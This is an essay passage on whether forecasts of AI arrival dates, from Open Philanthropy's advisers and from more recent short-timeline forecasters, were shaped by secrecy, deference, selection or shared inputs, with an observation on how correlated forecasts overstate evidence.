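The main testimony that people kept quiet about short timelines comes from someone who recalls a confidential talk in 2018 at which close advisers to Open Philanthropy took such timelines seriously. That person believes this kind of confidentiality was a significant part of how Open Philanthropy formed and signalled its beliefs.

This account is one person's memory of an event seven years earlier. We don't know who the hosts were, what dates they had in mind or how probable they thought those dates were. They were worried that other people would join the race to build AI, and the account doesn't suggest that they feared for their funding. If they told Open Philanthropy what they thought, as close advisers presumably did, their silence misled the public but not the funder.

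Someone replied that people should more often publish "hashes" of beliefs they can't share. A hash is a short code computed from a text that nobody can work out from the code alone. Once the author releases the text, anyone can check that it matches. If the hosts had published a hash in 2018, they could have kept their beliefs private at the time and later proved what those beliefs had been.

Better evidence comes from Toby Ord's 2017 exercise at the Future of Humanity Institute. Six of the eight people who drew probability curves had medians of 2035 or earlier, and the results stayed private until the argument of 2025. Colleagues there had answered a related question for Cotton-Barratt's 2015 paper. In their median answers, arrival within 20 years was about a fifth as likely as arrival 20 to 70 years away. The people and the questions were probably different, so the comparison doesn't show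 that anyone published a view they didn't hold. But a funder who read only what the institute had published would have got the wrong impression of what some of its best-known staff believed.

Some people who expected advanced AI early kept quiet for reasons unrelated to funders or races. Yudkowsky says he has long told people to stop trading timelines as if they were astrological signs. He thinks an honest "I don't know" is better than a detailed model built on false premises. If anyone insisted on knowing which way Cotra was wrong, he said, her dates were too late. Others in the thread estimated his median at around 2028 to 2030 from his half-serious remarks, which included an even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 2030.

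Karnofsky said he knew of very few people who had contradicted his 2021 probabilities with something equally specific that now looks more correct. He found Yudkowsky's statements vague and hard to interpret, but credited Kokotajlo with being more correct in one earlier exchange. A synthesis of forecasts can only include people who give a number. If those who expected AI soon were also more likely to think numerical forecasts were worthless, published forecasts would have leaned toward later dates even if nobody had discouraged them.

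### Evidence of correction

Long forecasts that sustained themselves should have been slow to change from within, but Cotra and Davidson, who both worked at the centre of the supposed loop, moved towards shorter timelines before ChatGPT made them respectable. Cotra cut about ten years from her median within two years of publishing it. Davidson had the basis of his shorter forecast in a spreadsheet by December 2021, three months after Karnofsky's synthesis. Karnofsky now thinks transformative AI is more likely than not by about 2031.

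The correction was only partial. The staff fixed problems they could find by thinking harder about the model, such as the omission of AI's effect on AI research. Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress required new measurements, and Davidson's 2023 report still used the old figure. This is what one would expect from shared inputs. Selection or silence don't easily explain it, because nobody had a motive to protect that number.

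People outside the funder's circle mostly expected AI later than Open Philanthropy did. If the loops had been holding Open Philanthropy's median late, outsiders should generally have expected AI sooner. The superforecasters gave later dates, and bond prices also implied a later arrival, if Chow and colleagues read them correctly. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a reanalysis of expert surveys, puts the median expert's chance of full automation at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. Karnofsky remembers his range of 10–50% by 2036 as a big bet on early arrival compared with what most people implicitly believed. One commenter added that Open Philanthropy's advisers had earned outsized returns by betting on faster AI progress than market prices implied.

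This comparison is less conclusive than it looks, because most outsiders had hardly thought about the question. People who had thought about it a great deal and reached their own view are a better comparison, and those people, including Kokotajlo and most of the group Ord polled, expected AGI earlier than Cotra did. But some of that group's dates are also evidence against deference and selection, because the institute was taking Open Philanthropy's money while several institute staff expected AGI much sooner than the funder's leadership did.

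### The recent cluster of short forecasts

Many prominent forecasts now fall around 2030 or earlier. A commenter in the thread who expects them to prove much too short listed Anthropic's prediction of a "country of geniuses" in a data centre by early 2027, the essay series *Situational Awareness*, and *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Kokotajlo's group. The commenter thought Cotra would deserve some credit for having argued for longer timelines if these forecasts turn out to be wrong.

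The same four loops could be at work here. Kokotajlo regards his forecasts as building on Cotra's, though another participant thought his models didn't build on hers at all. He remembers going through her spreadsheet, changing each parameter to what he thought more accurate, and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky objected that if the same method gives 2030 or 2050 equally well, the intuition must have come first and the parameters afterwards. Kokotajlo answered that, as far as he could tell, playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he admitted that people generally do fit models to their intuitions. Shah also says he is influenced most by the work descended from biological anchors, together with METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. If those measurements turn out to be a poor guide to ordinary work, everyone who relies on them will make the same mistake.

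Deference among forecasters is as hard to rule out as it was in 2022. A commenter on *Broad timelines* gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, and adds that deferring to other experts wouldn't make these dates much later. That agreement is reassuring only if the other experts reached their dates independently.

As for selection, Tallinn has given Kokotajlo's group $3.3 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and some of the shortest forecasts come from companies that are raising money to build the technology. These facts don't show that anyone's forecast is insincere, but Cotra's salary didn't show that about hers either.

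In one documented case, Yudkowsky thought the title *AI 2027* would damage its authors' credibility once 2027 came, but he said nothing because he didn't expect objecting to have any effect. Kokotajlo replied that the authors had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project, weren't set on the title, and would probably have changed it if he had complained. Yudkowsky noted this as a possible error on his part.

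Not everyone has moved to earlier dates. Barnett still puts his median for transformative AI, on Cotra's demanding definition, at around 2045, and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel gave a median of 2050 for its definition of AGI, assuming it arrives this century. Most outsiders still expect later dates than the people closest to the subject. That pattern was some evidence that Open Philanthropy's old median was not held artificially late, but it is also some evidence that the new early forecasts reinforce one another, since we would see the same pattern if a small group had talked itself into early dates. The outsiders' poor record on AI benchmarks is a good reason to discount their view, but it doesn't make the insiders' forecasts any more independent of one another.

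We will at least be able to check the short forecasts sooner. But counting how many people were right or wrong will overstate the evidence if their forecasts are correlated. Ten forecasts with a pairwise correlation of 0.7 provide only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones.
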